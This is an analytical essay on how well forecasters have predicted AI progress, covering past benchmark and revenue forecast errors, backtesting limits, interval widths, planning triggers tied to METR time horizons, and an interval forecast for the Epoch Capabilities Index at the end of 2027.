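In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt opened a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests, including MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their forecasts for June 2022 with the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey of 421 people, and AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) covers the group's own scenario. The table takes the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel from *What Experts and Superforecasters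 Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Measure and date | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 57.1% | 68% | too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), mid-2025 | AI 2027 | 85% | 74.5% | too high |
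| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 2025 survey | 62% | 82% | too low |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 2025 survey | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (coding), end of 2026 | Expert panel, late 2025 | 14% | 33% within weeks | too low |
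| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | probably too low |

The MATH forecast was the worst of these. The best score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%, about four times as far in log-odds as forecasters expected, and they had not expected 50% until 2025. The timing was unlucky, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, to predict the score for 2026, and the result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. Progress was slower than expected on only one of the four tests, a measure of how well models recognise images altered to cause errors.

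The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across four AI questions, experts had assigned an average probability of 24.6% to what happened and superforecasters 9.7%. For a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%, respectively. The forecasters also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

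AI progress in mathematics also surprised researchers. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

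Out-of-date starting figures explain some of the low forecasts. The 2025 survey gave the companies' latest revenue as $4.7 billion, but this total relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Applying the growth that respondents expected to the newer figure gives $22 billion, which removes about half the error, measured in doublings. The expert panel's question about time horizons also used an out-of-date starting figure. It opened on 20 April 2026 and listed the record as 1.5 hours, although Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for that model on 8 May.

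The panel's experts also seem to have used the slower of two available trends. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. Todd, a panel member, forecast 6 hours, which means doubling every four months. In early 2025 he had been unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, and had often forecast a pace halfway between the two trends.

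Raising every AI forecast would be risky. AI 2027 and the survey's coding forecast were too high, and American analysts made their Soviet estimates worse by correcting for their last mistake. Some forecasters have improved without a blanket correction. In July 2022, Steinhardt made new forecasts for MATH and MMLU a year ahead, and the results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of those forecasts, according to his *AI forecasting two years in*.

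### Backtests on a short record

In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but did not clearly beat the second rule. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the rules did well partly because many of the others concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, anyone who forecasts AI by judgement should show that their judgement beats a trend line.

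A convincing backtest needs many separate cases, and AI has few. When Epoch AI compared eight curves in April 2026, its forecasts of time horizons started from data up to January 2024. The 27 months between those dates contain only four six-month periods that do not overlap, and only the first ended before reasoning models appeared. By comparison, Farmer and Lafond had data on 53 technologies. AI forecasters can backtest a rule over six or twelve months on several measures, but they should report how many separate periods the test covers. A good result is only weak evidence that the rule will forecast well three years ahead.

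Another problem arises when AI systems are the forecasters, because a model may have learned the outcome of a past event in training or may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has matched the best human forecasters. Having the systems forecast events that have not happened yet avoids the problem.

### Intervals that widen

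For both MATH and MMLU, the 2022 result was far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution. The contest's website limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained the miss on MMLU, but he thought his MATH forecast would very likely have missed anyway.

Farmer and Lafond's formula gives wider intervals for more distant dates, but it needs an estimate of the yearly shocks, and AI records are too short to give a good one. A forecaster can get a minimum width from the disagreement over the growth rate. Doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months give forecasts that differ by a factor of 1.8 after six months and by a factor of 29 after three years. An interval for 2029 that is only a few times wider than one for next summer therefore leaves out most of this uncertainty.

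### Several measures, and inputs apart from results

Averaging several measures reduces error only if their errors are at least partly independent. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three measures to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The measures were time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up engineers. All three gave similar dates, which made Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, somewhat more confident.

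That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Averaging three equally accurate estimates reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.7.

The speed-up measure also splices two different statistics. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, it rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, but the first figure is a median for some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo more cautiously assumed a speed-up of 2 now, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and five months for the excess over 1 to double. Going from an excess of 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated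 coder at about May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the date would be about November 2027.

Forecasting inputs separately from results shows where people disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel largely agreed about how much computing there would be, but not about how well AI would perform. Depending on the group, it expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to between 83 and 92 by 2030. On the coding test, the median expert forecast 33% for 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters forecast at least 60%. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts and superforecasters both thought physical computing was unlikely to accelerate sharply, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the part most likely to speed up.

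Outsiders can see buildings and power connections, but they can't always see training runs. The AI Futures Project, for example, could not tell whether anyone had carried out a larger training run than GPT-4.5's by the end of 2025. Forecasters can use the visible inputs and state separately how they assume computing power translates into ability, giving that assumption its own margin of error.

### Areas, grades and rival teams

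O'Hanlon's breakdown into areas suits AI because progress has been uneven. The most useful division may be between work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and work that it can't. Effects on the world need a separate category. The respondents whose forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result underestimated revenue by almost half. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

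Each narrow area has little data. The coding score that jumped to 33% was five correct answers out of 15, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. The best earlier models had each solved one question, but together they had solved three. Each area needs a test with enough questions to show a trend, and the list of areas should stay the same between forecasts.

Grading past forecasts also requires a fixed list of predictions. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project put progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027, and in August at 70% to 90%. Between the two gradings it dropped some predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 coding score that had been too high, so the grade may have risen without any change in the pace of AI. The method of averaging also matters. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave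 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing. Progress on time horizons was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which curve counted as the prediction. The group had to choose because the graph published with the scenario contained an error.

These problems could be found because the group published its method, which most forecasters do not. The yearly State of AI Report also grades its own forecasts, and rates 33 of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Because the forecasts had no probabilities attached, readers can't tell whether getting 48% right is good, since that depends on how surprising the forecasts were. Outside grading also helps. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) marked Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would do an AI researcher's work by 2027 as still open in June 2026.

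Being right about next year's test scores is also weak evidence that someone is right about 2050. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on risks by 2100.

Governments have also used rival teams. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, the same secret evidence its own analysts used. The panel judged Soviet aims to be more threatening than the CIA did, and several of its weapons estimates proved far too high. Its members had been chosen largely because they already thought the CIA too complacent, so the direction of their disagreement was predictable. For AI, Sarma and colleagues want independent groups, separate from the companies whose future they predict, to attack the assumptions of influential models. It would also help if each team had to name in advance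 a measurement on which it expects to be right and the others wrong.

Using rival forecasting teams has become much cheaper because the forecasters can be AIs. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. Planners often need answers to conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the pace of progress, and AI forecasters are still weaker on these.

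### Planning without a point forecast

Some planning methods do not require a forecast of when a capability will arrive. One is assumption-based planning, which RAND developed for the US Army and James Dewar and colleagues described in 1993. Planners list the assumptions an existing plan depends on, then pick out those that could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime and would force a change of plan if they did. For each of these, they define signposts, which are observable signs that the assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping actions, which make failure less likely, and hedging actions, which prepare for it.

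Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, went further in *Driving in the Dark* (2011), arguing that long-range predictions about national security fail so regularly that planners should expect it. He advised them to make decisions faster, put off the ones that can wait, buy adaptable equipment, build more of it for short-term use, and keep competing approaches alive. He wanted the military to depend less on accurate predictions, though he did not think it could stop predicting altogether.

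Sarma and colleagues similarly suggest that planners rethink any plan based on slow AI progress once AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or once it has largely automated more than half of AI research.

A signpost like that can come too late. Suppose a hospital group's security plan assumes that attackers cannot automate software work that would take an expert 80 hours, or two working weeks. Its hedge is to replace its oldest internet-connected systems, which takes six months. If the 50% time horizon doubles every four months and the group waits until it reaches 80 hours, it will be about 226 hours when the work is finished. The group needs a lower trigger:

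$$\text{trigger} = A\cdot 2^{-(L+r+\Delta)/d}.$$

Here $A$ is the level at which the assumption fails, $L$ is the response time, $r$ is the delay between a measurement and its publication, $\Delta$ is the time between measurements and $d$ is the doubling time. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the horizon passes the trigger just after a measurement. The table assumes that $r$ is one month.

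| Time between measurements | Growth between measurements | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 20 hours |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 17 hours |
| 4 months | 2 times | 12 hours |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3 hours |

To keep growth between measurements below 50%, someone has to measure at least every 2.3 months. The group could still measure yearly, but it would have to act at three hours, a level that GPT-5 passed in August 2025, and might replace its systems long before it needed to. If it measured every two months, it could wait until 17 hours to act. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 was at least 16 hours, so on these assumptions the group should have started at about that time.

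Measurement error lowers the trigger further. If readings have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the group would have to act when a reading reaches about 9.5 hours to be 95% sure of not being late. Readings taken close together also give a poor estimate of the growth rate. With errors of that size, two readings must be about 5.5 months apart before the expected growth between them exceeds the noise. The group should therefore check the level every two months but estimate the growth rate over a longer period.

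Public measurements have not come that often. On 6 October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* still listed METR's latest update as 8 May. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2.4 in five months. A planner who relies on METR alone should use that five-month gap in the formula or pay for extra tests.

### What does not carry over

O'Hanlon could forecast sonar 20 years ahead because it changes slowly. A time horizon that doubled every four months for 20 years would double 60 times, growing from one minute to about two trillion years. The growth must stop or the measure must lose its meaning long before then, so the trend supports forecasts of a year or two at most.

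Slow procurement helped defence analysts because they could count the missile launchers already under construction. Forecasters can do the same with data centres, which take years to build, but not with AI models, because a new one can follow its predecessor within three months. Slow procurement would also ruin a hedge against AI, since a security system that takes five years to buy would arrive 15 doublings after the order.

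Analysts also had a stable unit in launchers, which they could count the same way in 1962 and 1972 even though the missiles differed. But when METR changed its tasks in January 2026, the time horizons of models it had already tested changed too.

Finally, an AI forecast can change the pace of development. Companies base their spending partly on the trends they expect, and a government that believes a forecast of rapid progress may slow that progress, making the forecast look wrong. Cold War estimates also influenced weapons programmes, but AI developers read the forecasts, help to write them and can respond within months. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without predicting whether governments will intervene. Stating such a condition makes a forecast clearer, provided the forecaster also says what would violate it.

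### A forecast for the end of 2027

The following forecast is for the best score of any public model on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 December 2027. It assumes steady growth and no government-imposed or industry-wide slowdown.

According to Epoch AI, the index's scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161. That is 31 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score after 26 months, or a rise of 14.3 points a year. Sixteen more months at that rate give a central forecast of 180.

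An older estimate provides a rough check. Ho and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on their original scale, so one of their units is about 24 index points. They estimated growth of 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points. Adding one year's growth to GPT-5's score gives 163 for August 2026, which is two points too high.

Epoch AI recalculates the scores as new results arrive, and the August 2026 figure comes from a different group. To avoid splicing scores from different versions, whoever checks the forecast should download the whole index on one day and, if necessary, rescale it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. New tests could still shift the newest models' scores relative to those of older models, so the forecast allows for an error of three points.

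Growth was 17 points a year between the first two readings and 11 between the last two. The difference suggests lasting shocks of about 4.5 points a year, but three readings leave only one degree of freedom, so a forecast interval based on them alone would extend more than 80 points either way. The forecast instead uses judgement to set the shocks at five points a year and the error in each new score at two points.

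| Source of error | Assumed size | Variance in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting shocks, including their effect on the estimated rate | 5 points a year | 54 |
| August 2026 score | 2 points | 10 |
| December 2027 score | 2 points | 4 |
| Changes to the index | 3 points | 9 |

**Interval.** The variances add up to 77, a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The 95% prediction interval runs from 163 to 197.

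A best score below 163 or above 197 would count against steady growth at the 2024–2026 rate. If progress stopped, the best score would stay near 161. If the whole frontier improved by 29 points a year, as Anthropic's newest models have on the company's own index, the best score would reach about 200. A score of 190 would fit steady growth and the faster pace about equally well.
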